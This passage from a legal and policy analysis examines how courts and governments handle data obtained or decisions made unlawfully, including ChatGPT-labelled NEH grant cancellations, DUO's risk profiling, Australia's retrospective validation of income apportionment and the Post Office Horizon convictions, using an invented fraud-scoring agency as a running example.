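All of these rulings are preliminary, and the trial courts have yet to give final judgment. The First Circuit heard the government's appeal against the Massachusetts order on 7 October. The judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the exception could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. They appear not to have ruled yet. In the meantime, ICE is barred from looking at data it received 16 months ago.

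### An order to delete, and a stay

In a case about Social Security records, a judge ordered deletion before the litigation was over. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had gained access to Social Security Administration systems that hold medical and bank details, among other things, and unions and a retirees' group sued. In April 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland largely barred the agency from giving the team data that identified people, and ordered the team to "disgorge and delete" any such data it had obtained since 20 January.

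On 6 June the Supreme Court stayed her order during the appeal, with three justices dissenting, so the team could use the records again. If its members had already deleted their copies, they could have recovered most of the data from the Social Security Administration, which still had the originals. But they would have lost any lists or analyses they had built from the data, and investigators would have lost evidence of what the team had taken.

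In January 2026 the government corrected its earlier account to the court, saying that DOGE staff had shared data in March 2025 through Cloudflare, an outside service that the agency had not approved for this purpose. The agency could not tell exactly what they had shared or whether the data was still on Cloudflare. Sealing or deleting data would not have helped with a copy that the agency did not know about.

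### Choosing between sealing and deletion

Deletion protects people from whoever holds their data, because nobody can leak a deleted file or reopen it when a new minister becomes interested in it. Sealing the data preserves it as evidence, but relies on an organisation that obtained it unlawfully to keep it secure. There is some reason to worry about this at ICE. TIGTA found that problems from a 2023 security review were still unresolved when the addresses arrived, and that ICE had missed three deadlines for reporting its progress on them. The IRS's next inspection was due in April 2026, but a partial government shutdown postponed it.

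One answer is to remove the holder's access to the sealed copy. ICE could return the addresses to the IRS, which already has the originals. The invented agency could encrypt its scores and give the key to the court or an independent custodian. Claimants would still have their evidence, and the agency couldn't quietly start using the scores again.

Sealing is also easier to reverse than deletion. If the appeal in Massachusetts succeeds, ICE can open its file the same day. Whether an organisation can recover from deletion depends on who else has the data. ICE could ask the IRS for the addresses again, but it would have to submit a proper request. The invented agency has the only copy of its fraud scores. It could recreate them only with the exact version of the model and the data it held on each claimant at the time, and a court may have made it give up both.

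A broken seal usually leaves traces, such as an unexplained entry in the access log, a letter that quotes a score, or an arrest at an address that appears only in the sealed file. The agency can also look for stray copies by searching mailboxes, backups and other databases for a few unusual records from the sealed set. If it has deleted the data instead of sealing it, it may not recognise a surviving copy. Talwani's order makes no exception for this kind of search, so ICE would probably need her permission to use the addresses in this way. Judges who seal data should name someone who may open it to search for copies.

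In most cases, I expect the best interim course is to keep one complete copy under seal and delete the duplicates, unless a preservation order covers them. Before the duplicates are deleted, someone should record where they were and who had used them. The seal should have a review date, because the copy could still leak after the last claimant's time to sue has run out. At the end of the case, a court or regulator may still order the deletion of that copy and of the model.

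## Deciding whether each past decision still stands

Once the scores are sealed, the hypothetical agency can start reviewing the decisions that used them. Suppose it stopped one woman's benefit in March, and her file holds a fraud score of 93, a tax return and a caseworker's note. Whether that decision stands depends on what the score contributed, whether anything else supports the result, whether she can still appeal, and who has acted on the decision since.

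### Reviewing a single decision

The score may have been the only reason for the decision, if the caseworker saw 93 and stopped the payment. It may have been a material reason, if the caseworker weighed it with other evidence and might have decided differently without it. It may only have triggered an inquiry, if the payment was stopped because of what a later home visit found. Or it may have played no part, for example because the woman had already reported that her partner had moved in.

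If the score was a material reason, a reviewer can disregard it and ask whether the rest of the file still justifies the decision. This works well where the law fixes the result. For example, someone who lives with a partner doesn't qualify for a single parent's benefit, regardless of what the caseworker thought of the score. But where the caseworker had a choice, such as whether to add a penalty, the reviewer would be guessing what the caseworker would have chosen without the score, so the agency should make the decision again.

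The reviewer also has to check that an independent ground is in fact independent. If the tax return was on file before the model scored the claim, it probably counts. If the caseworker asked for it because of the score, the reviewer may have to disregard it along with the score. The return looks the same in both cases, so the reviewer needs to know when and why the caseworker requested it.

Even a decision based only on the score may stand if the deadline for appeal has passed, unless local law lets the woman reopen it or the agency chooses to. If other people have relied on the decision, that mostly limits the remedy. For example, if the housing department gave her flat to another family after her benefit stopped, the agency can pay her the missing money, but it would be hard to justify evicting the family.

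### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million, after one of its employees asked ChatGPT which projects related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) held that the cancellations had no legal effect in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Most cases on past decisions involve much simpler software, so this one is unusually close to the invented agency's case.

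The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and museum projects. Congress gave the agency's chair the power to award grants, but the chair must normally hear from a council of 26 private citizens first. Expert panels and staff review each proposal before it reaches the council. The agency rarely terminated grants. One senior official could recall only a couple of cases in about 20 years, and the examples he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms.

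In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated the connection of grants made under President Biden to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Then, on 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

Fox looked for more grants to cut among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each project's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no with an explanation, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications.

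The question required very little for a yes. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, for old recordings of Boston Pops concerts, and for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes. It sometimes answered no, as it did for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature, but it answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans. McMahon used these two cases to show that race had made the difference.

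Fox copied the answers into the lists of grants to cancel. Those lists grew to about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years were left in place. The DEI label was the sole reason for cancellation in 1,057 cases. The rest were cancelled because the previous administration had awarded them. One version of the cancellation letter told grantees that their grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, but DOGE had not checked whether any grantee had broken them. A standard phrase like this is not an independent ground for cancellation, so a reviewer at the invented agency should look for the facts behind any similar wording in its files.

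McMahon found three defects in the cancellations. Cancelling grants because of the viewpoint they seemed to express, or their association with Biden, violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. Counting race, sex, religion and similar characteristics against a project violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. DOGE also had no legal power to cancel the grants, which was enough to undermine every cancellation, whatever the grant's label.

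The government attributed any classification by viewpoint to ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument because government staff had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She held that AI-generated classifications become the government's own when it uses them in official action.

The government also said that the court would have to examine each grant to see whether its label was right. McMahon replied that the labels' accuracy made no difference, because a "yes" led to cancellation whether or not the project had anything to do with DEI. Every grantee therefore had the same complaint, and she could decide for all of them at once. If the law forbids the criterion, a deployer can't defend its decisions by showing that the model applied it accurately.

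### Why the signature and the rescission had limited effects

The cancellation letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, so on paper the right official had made the decision. McMahon called the use of McDonald's name a "fig leaf". DOGE staff had drafted the letters, typed his signature and sent them from addresses outside the agency. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had supplied the reasons. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

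McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants had survived while similar ones had not, and McMahon gave more weight to the emails. If he had studied the projects and chosen for himself, the government would have had a much stronger argument that it had the power to end the grants. It would still have lost on constitutional grounds, because the criteria were unlawful no matter who applied them.

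McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the letters, treat them as having no effect and notify every affected grantee. She barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds, but the NEH may still end an individual grant for a lawful reason.

McMahon did not order the government to pay. Under the Tucker Act, someone who claims more than $10,000 under a federal contract generally has to go to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but has no general power to set aside an unlawful decision. She could therefore restore the grants, but a scholar whom the NEH still refuses to pay may need to bring a second case in the Court of Federal Claims.

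Many grantees had already made plans that depended on the money. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the antiquities trade. Her complaint said that the agency had required her to take a year's leave from her job. The grant was cancelled four weeks before the grant period was due to start. Reliance of this kind is a reason to undo a decision. If the government had passed the money to other scholars, and they had taken leave too, their reliance would have been a reason to let the cancellations stand, and restoring the original grants would have been much harder. But McMahon had barred the government since the summer of 2025 from committing the money elsewhere.

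The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. That month McMahon set aside 2.5% of the grant money for possible lawyers' fees, after the plaintiffs asked for 15%. The scholarly associations have a separate appeal about office closures and programme cuts (ACLS, 2026), and its outcome won't determine whether the cancelled grants stand.

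McMahon's power to hear the case may be the ruling's weakest point. In 2025 the Supreme Court let the National Institutes of Health keep its grant terminations in force for the time being, because the challengers had probably gone to the wrong court. McMahon said that case was different because it arose under a general statute on agency procedure, while hers involved constitutional claims and claims that officials had no authority to act. If the appeals court disagrees, the grantees could lose without any decision on whether officials may use ChatGPT in this way.

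### When the output only started an inquiry

ChatGPT's label could lead directly to a cancellation. At DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, a high risk score led at most to a home visit, and the agency based its fines on what its inspectors reported. A court hearing one of these cases has to decide whether it can still rely on the inspector's findings if the student was unlawfully selected for the visit.

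DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports that the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO's risk factors were based on "experience and common sense", with no objective justification. DUO used them to select and check about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. The authority held that selecting students this way violated the GDPR, but its finding did not annul anyone's fine.

The Overijssel court went further in October 2024 and excluded the evidence from one home visit as unlawfully obtained. But according to Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*, the judge also thought that the inspectors' findings were too weak to justify the decision and that the student would have won anyway. The ruling therefore does not settle what should happen when a careful inspector finds clear proof that a student lives with her parents.

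Inspectors often spent too little time on a visit, or relied on questionable conversations with neighbours when the student was out. DUO had already lost a quarter of the cases students brought. After the Overijssel ruling, the minister expected DUO to lose the 23 reviews students had requested by then, and decided to offer refunds to everyone affected.

Dutch administrative courts do not automatically exclude unlawfully obtained evidence. Their usual test comes from a 1992 Supreme Court tax judgment. A court excludes evidence if the authority obtained it in a way so contrary to what people can expect of a properly behaving government that using the evidence would be unacceptable in any circumstances. An inspector's mistake in filling in the wrong form would fall far short of this test, while discrimination by the state is much more likely to meet it.

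The invented agency might therefore keep the results of its inquiries under a test like the Dutch one. It relied on a statute that appeared valid when it collected the phone records, and nobody has shown that its model singled people out by origin. The claimants would reply that a list of whom they called, and from where, is very revealing. Their case would be even stronger if the agency's own lawyers had warned it about the statute and it had carried on.

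The main argument for keeping an inquiry's findings is that the facts would have been the same if the inspector had picked the address at random. A student who lives with her parents does not qualify for the larger grant, however DUO found out where she lives.

DUO's fines are harder to judge because they were not based on a risk score alone. If evidence from an inquiry could always be used, DUO's discriminatory selection would have had no effect on any fine, and the agency would have had little reason to change it. The inquiry also harmed students, who had to let an inspector look round their rooms because of a profile that should never have been used to select them. Criminal courts have their own rules for evidence of this kind.

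### Sorting 10,000 decisions

Suppose the invented agency has used the model in 10,000 decisions to stop a benefit, and its reviewers have sorted them all. The score was the only ground in 1,500 decisions. In 5,500, it triggered an inquiry that found evidence, and in 3,000, the file contains an independent ground. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example has no mixed cases, where a caseworker weighed the score with other evidence.

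| What the court holds | Decisions that fall | What happens to the rest |
|---|---:|---|
| A score alone cannot justify a decision | 1,500 | 8,500 stand on other evidence |
| Unlawful selection also spoils what the inquiry found | 7,000 | 3,000 stand on an independent ground |
| The people who made the decisions had no power to make them | 10,000 | None stand, but an authorised official may be able to decide again |

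The humanities grants belong in the bottom row. People without the authority to cancel them had cancelled all of them, so McMahon did not need to decide whether the NEH could lawfully have cancelled a particular grant.

The first two rows differ by 5,500 decisions, and whether those decisions stand depends on a single legal question. The agency would be wise to get an answer before it hires staff to reopen files. It could choose a few typical cases in which the score triggered an inquiry, including some with strong evidence, and ask a tribunal to decide them first. In the meantime, it can start correcting the other 1,500 decisions, since none of them stands under any of these views.

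Finality could reduce all three totals. If the time for appealing has passed for 80% of each group, and the law does not require the agency to reopen final decisions, it has to reopen only 300, 1,400 or 2,000. It may still choose to reopen the others, as the Dutch government did.

Poor records would increase the number of decisions at risk. Suppose that in 1,000 of the 3,000 apparently safe cases, nobody recorded when the tax return arrived or why the caseworker had asked for it. The agency may have received those returns only because of the score. If so, and if unlawful selection makes an inquiry's findings unusable, as many as 8,000 decisions could be overturned. The agency should treat these 1,000 cases as though the score had triggered the request, because it was responsible for keeping the records and the claimants cannot supply the missing information.

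### The defence that a human decided

An agency that loses its legal basis for a model will often say that the model only gave advice, and it may be right. The Austrian employment service won its case because its advisers had real power to override the profiling algorithm. But having a human in the process proves very little. Fox and Cavanaugh themselves decided which grants to cancel, although Congress had not given them that power.

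The official who had the power must also have used it. McMahon noted that the government could not identify any case in which Fox had looked at ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and kept the grant. McDonald did disagree, but without effect. The invented agency's caseworkers would be in much the same position if they had never cleared a claimant with a high score, or if a supervisor had reversed them whenever they did.

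Officials also need some basis for trusting the system's outputs. Huq draws this requirement from a 1976 British case about schools in Tameside. The education secretary ordered a newly elected council to drop its plan to keep selective grammar schools, because he doubted that it could choose the pupils in time if teachers refused to help. He had not found out whether the council could manage without them, and Lord Diplock thought the secretary had failed to inform himself properly. A caseworker who accepts a score of 93 without knowing whether anyone has tested the model is in a similar position.

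Huq's argument for extending the Tameside case to AI does not rest on a ruling about an AI system. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether the existing standard, under which courts rarely intervene, is demanding enough. He suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights at risk.

To prove that a caseworker really decided, the agency would need a record of:

- the legal power under which the caseworker acted
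- which documents the caseworker opened before deciding, and for how long
- the reasons, in the caseworker's own words and written before anyone complained
- what the caseworker knew about how the model worked and how often it was wrong
- how often caseworkers departed from the model, and whether their decisions then took effect

Statements that officials write after a lawsuit begins are much less persuasive. In the humanities case, the government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of more than 1,400 cancellations, and none explained how anyone had chosen the grants. McMahon ordered it to look again, and it produced about 3,700 more, including the material on ChatGPT. Officials had also set messages on Signal, a messaging app, to delete automatically. McMahon refused to penalise the government for this, partly because the plaintiffs had won without the messages. An agency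 whose messages are deleted could lose its best evidence that its staff used their own judgment.

The rate at which caseworkers override a model can be misleading too. They may agree with it 95% of the time because they defer to it, or because it is usually right. A better test is to give a sample of old files to new caseworkers, with the score and the original decision removed. Suppose the first caseworkers stopped the benefit in 90 of 100 cases. If the new ones would stop it in 87, the score probably made little difference, but if they would stop it in only 50, about 40 of the original decisions may have depended on it. The new caseworkers may also be more reluctant to stop benefits because they know the system lost in court. The agency should therefore include some files that the model never scored, to see how much more reluctant they are in general.

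Even if this defence succeeds, it may not save the decision. Showing that the score was not the sole reason could move a case out of the group of 1,500. But if the score led the caseworker to investigate, the case moves into the group of 5,500, and the agency still has to defend how it chose whom to investigate. At DUO, staff had the final say on whom to visit, and their choices made the bias in the risk list worse.

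## Correcting thousands of decisions: refund, recalculation or a new law

The invented agency has 10,000 decisions to review, which a few dozen caseworkers could probably finish in a year or two. But an unlawful method used for decades can produce millions of decisions, and many records may have disappeared. The authority then has to correct the decisions in bulk. It can refund everyone, pay everyone a standard sum, or ask the legislature for retrospective validation, a statute that makes past unlawful acts lawful. Each option gets some cases wrong because nobody has checked them individually. The choice largely determines whether the state or the people it dealt with bear the cost of those errors.

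Australia chose validation for income apportionment, a method officials used for about 30 years to calculate welfare debts. The method is simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, but the government published a detailed comparison of the alternatives that is useful to anyone facing the same problem with an AI system.

### Spreading a payslip over two fortnights

Until December 2020, Australian law counted wages in the benefit fortnight in which someone "first earned, derived or received" them. But pay periods often ran across two of these fortnights, and many payslips did not show which days the person had worked, so officials at Services Australia, which runs the Centrelink benefits system, spread the wages evenly over the pay period.

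Matthew Chaplin, who worked in a grocery store while receiving youth allowance, earned A$473.55 in the week beginning Monday 4 August 2014, according to the High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026). One benefit fortnight ended that Wednesday. Apportionment would put three-sevenths of the money (A$202.95) in that fortnight and four-sevenths (A$270.60) in the next, even if he had worked only at the weekend.

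Moving income between fortnights can change a person's benefit because people can earn a certain amount in each fortnight before their benefit falls. Suppose the limit is A$150, and every dollar above it reduces the benefit by 50 cents. Someone who earns A$300 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$75. If officials put A$150 in each fortnight, she loses nothing. The error can also leave her with too little. If she earned enough in one fortnight to lose her whole benefit, spreading the income reduces her benefit in the next fortnight too.

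Chaplin argued that officials could not count wages if nobody could establish when he had earned them. In June 2026 the High Court unanimously disagreed and held that such wages should be counted in the fortnight he received them. He therefore owed A$806.16, instead of the A$911.98 officials had demanded in 2019.

### Six options for 5.5 million debts

By then the government had decided what to do about everyone else. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment*, which accompanied the bill in September 2025, estimated that the method might have affected 5.5 million debts, worth A$4.4 billion and belonging to about 3 million people. The debts were 19 years old on average, and people had fully repaid 97% of them. Services Australia had paused recovery of another 148,000 debts, worth A$1.1 billion.

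To find out how much difference the method made, Services Australia sampled 970 debts that involved wages. It had used apportionment in 614 of them, and 409 of those had enough information to recalculate. The debt fell in 272 cases, including 29 in which it disappeared, and rose in 126. The median change was less than A$100. The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025) gives the average fall as about A$194 and the average rise as about A$180. If the whole group resembled the sample, officials overcharged some people by around A$450 million in total and undercharged others by around A$190 million. These estimates are very rough because the sample left out payments before 2003 and debts with too little evidence.

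The department compared six options. The costs in the table are for the time of individuals, employers, banks and charities over ten years, and leave out the government's own spending.

| Option | What it would involve | Cost to others | Officials' score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | Leave about 160,000 recoveries and reviews on hold | Not calculated | −3 |
| Waive everything | Cancel or refund up to A$4.4 billion | Saves A$18.2 million | −1 |
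| Recalculate everything | Check 5.5 million debts by hand | A$1,422 million | −8 |
| Validate by statute | Make the method lawful for past debts | A$2.8 million | +1 |
| Validate, with a partial waiver | Also take up to A$200 off each paused debt | Saves A$0.8 million | +1 |
| Validate, with a payment scheme | Also pay people who apply | A$58.7 million | +2 |

Doing nothing would have left people with paused debts waiting indefinitely, and some said the wait had already delayed loans or jobs. The department estimated the harm at A$196 million a year, but got this figure by assuming that each paused case reduced someone's quality of life by 0.5%.

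The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare advocacy group, wanted the government to waive every affected debt. The department objected that this would mean refunding about A$4 billion, even though more than 90% of the debts in the sample were still above zero after recalculation. About 37% of the debts in question had nothing to do with apportionment, but officials could not tell which without opening each file. The department also thought a general waiver would be unfair to people who had to repay other welfare debts.

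Recalculation would have applied the law correctly, but it would have been very expensive. A simple case takes about 7.5 hours and a complex one 30. If 63% of the debts needed recalculating, as in the sample, the work would take 26 million hours even if every case were simple, or roughly a year's work for 15,000 people. Services Australia would also have had to send employers and banks about 2.6 million requests for old records. At the A$85 an hour that the department used for employers' time, a simple recalculation would cost about A$640, while the error it corrected would typically be under A$100.

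Validation alone would have avoided this work but given people nothing for the error. A partial waiver would have helped only those with paused debts, and the millions who had repaid theirs could reasonably have complained. The department therefore recommended validation with a payment scheme open to both groups.

### The scoring behind the choice

Senior officials scored each option's fairness and timeliness from −3 to +3 for each of six groups, then averaged the two scores. This method favours a quick law. Under plain validation, people with affected debts got −1 for fairness and +1 for timeliness, which averaged to zero. The method also gave employers who might have to search for old payslips the same weight as people who might have paid too much.

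The third criterion, lawfulness, made no difference to the scores because the department defined a lawful solution as one that legislation authorises, and any new Act meets that test.

The ranking was also closer than the rounded scores show. Before rounding, the payment scheme scored 1.5, plain validation 0.5 and the full waiver −0.5. The waiver lost one point for being unfair to other benefit recipients and another, for largely the same reasons, for being unfair to the broader public. If officials had deducted only one point, the waiver would have tied with plain validation. In *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025), the government's Office of Impact Analysis rated the work "adequate", the second-lowest of its four grades, and wanted more detailed figures on costs and benefits.

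I would give the sample more weight than the scores. The sample gives good reasons to reject both a full recalculation and a full refund, but it can't show whether the state should keep the money it overcharged.

### The law of December 2025

Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* became law on 4 December 2025. Under it, no earlier decision is or ever was invalid "merely because" officials used income apportionment. The rule covers wages earned from July 1991 to 6 December 2020. People can still argue that officials used the wrong wage figure or wrongly treated them as living with a partner.

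The Act also sets out how officials must calculate or review debts from that period from now on. If they know which fortnight the person earned the money in, they use that. If they know only the pay period, they apportion the money. If they know neither, they use the date of payment. If a claimant asks for a review today, officials may therefore apportion the money again, even though the High Court held that the old law required a different method.

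The Act leaves one other route open by preserving claims that people already had under the general law, meaning judge-made law rather than the benefits statutes. These probably include claims to recover money paid by mistake. Australia's constitution requires "just terms" when the federal government acquires property, so a law that abolished such claims might have been open to constitutional challenge. But few people will bring such a claim in the Federal Court over A$100 unless they can sue as a group.

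The validation expressly excludes Robodebt, the scheme that estimated debts from averaged tax data. But some people who received Robodebt notices replied with payslips, and officials recalculated their debts from those, probably using apportionment in many cases. The Parliamentary Library thought it unclear whether the exclusion covers these recalculated debts. The answer could affect many people, since about 202,000 members of the Robodebt class action had debts based on payslips, bank statements or similar information.

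### What people receive and what they give up

The payment equals the debt if the debt is under A$200. It is A$200 for debts from A$200 up to A$2,000, A$400 for those up to A$5,000, and A$600 for anything larger. People can receive a payment for each debt, so someone with five debts of A$300 could get A$1,000, while someone with a single debt of A$15,000 gets A$600.

The payment is probably more than most recipients lost, but it is much less likely to cover a large error. Services Australia also sampled debts that had reached a tribunal. When recalculation lowered those debts, the average reduction was A$608.

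Applications opened on 30 January 2026 and close on 29 January 2027, with another year for people in special circumstances. An applicant has 56 days after receiving an offer to accept it. Accepting means giving up any claim against the government over its use of apportionment, including through a class action. The wording of the Act does not limit this waiver to the debt for which the payment is made, but the Department of Social Services' *Acceptance & processing of a resolution payment* does. Anyone with several debts should get advice before accepting an offer for one of them.

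Services Australia can use software to approve payments on debts under A$2,000, but an officer has to make every refusal and a human has to carry out any review. According to the Department of Social Services' *Eligibility*, the software checks for a code that records why the debt arose and for other conditions, such as no recorded fraud prosecution. Under these rules, the government, rather than the applicant, will usually lose money if the software makes a mistake.

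These codes also weaken one of the arguments for making people apply. The department said it could not identify affected debts without a manual review, which is true if it needs to be certain. But the scheme requires only that apportionment was "reasonably likely" to have affected the debt, and a code can be enough to show that. About 48% of the debts belong to people who still receive Centrelink payments, so Services Australia should know how to reach them. It could probably have sent many of them an offer without waiting for an application.

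The department expected 900,000 people to apply over 1.6 million debts, and expected that it would find about 600,000 of those debts ineligible. That would leave around 1 million debts eligible for payments. Apportionment probably affected about 3.5 million debts, although some are too old to qualify. In *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026), Victoria Legal Aid, which had represented Chaplin, called on the government to contact the people affected.

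### What the government did not waive

Australia did not waive most of these debts, contrary to press reports. The Act requires officials to waive a debt under A$250 if they raise or change it after 20 March 2026. It also cancelled amounts under A$250 that were in the agency's records on that date but had not yet become formal debts. The minister expected these changes to lead to about 1.2 million waivers in 2025–26. Those waivers mostly concerned a backlog that had built up during the pandemic and natural disasters, and had no particular connection with apportionment.

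The average paused debt was A$7,880, so the new threshold does not help most people who still owe money. The Department of Social Services' *Do you have a Centrelink debt?* (2026) warns applicants to the payment scheme that a payment "doesn't get rid of your debt" and that Services Australia may ask them to start repaying it again. Someone who owes A$7,880 can therefore accept A$600 and still have to repay the debt.

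The Act widened officials' power to waive debts in special circumstances, such as when an abusive partner forced someone to give false information. This could help some people with apportioned debts, but they must show that they qualify.

### Robodebt and the full refund

Robodebt also averaged income, but over much longer periods. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly between fortnights and compared the result with what the person had told Centrelink. Someone who worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have earned money all year. If she could not find old payslips to disprove this, she might receive a demand for money she had never owed. Apportionment at least started from a real payslip and spread the wages over the period it covered, usually a week or two.

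In November 2019 the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, who had a Robodebt. The following year it said it would refund about A$721 million on 470,000 debts. It refunded or cancelled every debt that relied even partly on averaged tax data, so some people who had been overpaid kept the money.

In addition to the refunds, a class action settled for A$112 million in 2020. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the scheme needed a change in the law. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, and on the same day it introduced the bill to validate income apportionment.

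There were good reasons for treating the two methods differently. Robodebt's averages were poor evidence that any debt existed, and lawyers had warned officials at the start. With apportionment, most people in the sample did owe something, and the department described the mistake as a genuine misunderstanding. Still, the number of debts must have influenced the decision. A government can refund 470,000 debts much more easily than 5.5 million, so an unlawful practice may be harder to undo the longer it lasts.

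### What it cost to pay back DUO's students

Refunding everyone can be expensive even when the group is small. When the Dutch minister reversed all of DUO's fines and recoveries, the refunds came to €47 million, or about €4,700 for each of the 10,000 students. The government budgeted another €14 million to run the scheme, or €1,400 per student, even though nobody had to decide who had cheated. If administration cost as much per person in Australia, it would exceed the value of all the debts. A larger scheme should cost less per person to run, but would probably still be expensive.

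The later €80 million compensation scheme pays students either €2,000 or €500. About half of the money is for administration, which could continue until 2030. Even with small standard payments, someone has to find the students, check who qualifies, and handle complaints.

Students who had cheated can receive the compensation as well as the refund. This can be defended because the compensation is for how DUO selected them. Australia's scheme excludes anyone whose debt led to a fraud conviction. The case for that exclusion is weaker than it may appear, because the payments are for a miscalculation, and officials can also miscalculate the debt of someone who committed fraud.

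### Undoing convictions by statute

The government contacted 159 people whose prosecutions between 2018 and 2023 had involved income apportionment, and prosecutors withdrew all the active cases by December 2023. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was concerned that the 2025 bill did not address wrongful prosecutions. Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* tells people that they can appeal against a conviction or sentence, and argues that a wrong debt figure does not change an intention to commit fraud. That is a fair point, but the amount can affect the sentence, and if the correct debt was zero, it may also be harder to prove any fraud.

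Britain had many more doubtful convictions to correct and did not rely on individual appeals alone. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, reported false shortfalls in branch accounts. Prosecutors relied on it to prosecute sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, and courts convicted more than 900 people. By early 2024, courts had overturned only about 100 of those convictions on appeal.

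The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on the day it took effect in May 2024. It covers offences such as theft, fraud and false accounting allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018 in connection with a post office business using the Horizon software. Nobody had to prove that the software caused a particular shortfall. Scotland passed its own law.

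The fault in these cases was unreliable evidence. Their legal basis was valid, because theft was a crime throughout and the courts had the power to try it. The Act is therefore relevant here as a model for correcting decisions in bulk. It undid official acts, whereas Australia's law protected them.

The main objection was that Parliament was doing the work of the courts and would probably clear some guilty people. The government accepted this risk because hundreds of innocent people would otherwise have waited years, and some had already died. To claim compensation, people had to sign a statement that they had not committed the offence. The Act excluded people whose appeals the Court of Appeal had already rejected, which was hard on those who had challenged their convictions early.

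### When a retrospective law is justified

The case for Australia's law is that it gave millions of people a definite answer without years of correspondence about small sums. It also protected those whose debts had been too low. About 31% of the recalculated debts went up, and many people would have been distressed to receive a new demand for money they thought they had repaid 15 years ago. Reopening old files also takes staff away from paying current claims. Refunds can be very slow even when the government accepts that it owes them. In a separate matter, SBS's *Nearly 44,000 Australians are owed Centrelink refunds. Some died without knowing* reports that only 338 people had received their money.

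However, the law lets the government declare its own unlawful actions lawful after the fact. Anglicare Australia, a charity, objected that validation denied people the chance to have their cases properly considered. Parliament can validate Centrelink's miscalculations, but people who misreport their income have to repay the difference, and Victoria Legal Aid points out that Centrelink can pursue them however old the debt is. An agency that expects Parliament to validate its errors has less reason to check whether its methods are lawful.

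The government's replies are only partly convincing. The department argued that apportionment must have been reasonable because it "went largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades". But to notice it, a claimant had to compare the days she worked with the dates of her benefit fortnights and know what the statute required. When Services Australia tested letters about apportionment on its customers, it found the method difficult to explain. The Parliamentary Library noted that the bill's explanatory memorandum gave no justification for changing the law retrospectively, although a separate human rights statement mentioned the cost of recalculation.

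The payments are a better response because the government admits the error and gives up some of the benefit. The whole package was expected to cost A$286.4 million over the budget period. But people who never hear about the scheme get nothing, and those with the largest losses get too little.

Parliament could have dealt with both problems without recalculating every debt. It could have promised that no old debt would rise, made offers to the people it could identify, and let anyone who found the offer too low request a recalculation under the old law. Most people would probably have taken the A$200, since the typical change was under A$100. The department did not consider this option. If everyone had requested a recalculation, the process would have been nearly as slow as reviewing every debt, so the government would have needed to make the standard payment attractive.

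Validation is also usually limited to defects that the legislature could have avoided by passing a proper law earlier. Australia's parliament could have authorised apportionment in 1991, so it could approve it in 2025. Congress could not validate the cancellation of the humanities grants, because the judge found that the government had violated the Constitution. An ordinary statute will not help the invented agency either if it loses its phone records because access to them breached a constitutional right.

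The Australian Act sets out apportionment in four steps, so members of parliament could see exactly what they were approving, and anyone with a payslip can check the result. Nobody can write out the fraud model's rule like this, because it is a machine-learning model. A law validating every decision that used its scores would also approve errors that nobody had found yet, including any discrimination. Before asking for such a law, the agency should recalculate a random sample of decisions without the score and publish how many change, by how much and for whom. The sample should include cases with poor records, because Australia could not measure the error in a third of the affected debts from its sample.

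## Evidence in American criminal cases

The invented agency's prosecutors have charged some claimants with fraud, and some of their evidence comes from phone records the agency had no right to obtain. In an American court, a defendant can ask the judge to suppress such evidence, meaning to keep it out of the trial. The judge may agree that the search was unconstitutional and still admit the evidence, because American courts decide separately whether officials broke the law and whether the defendant gets a remedy.

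### The exclusionary rule

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches but does not specify what should happen to evidence from such searches. In 1914 the Supreme Court barred federal prosecutors from using this evidence, and in 1961 it extended this exclusionary rule to state courts. The rule also covers evidence that police find because of an unlawful search, known as the fruit of the poisonous tree. If officers search a flat unlawfully and find the key to a storage unit, a judge may have to exclude both the key and the unit's contents. Some lawyers now apply the same metaphor to AI models trained on unlawful data.

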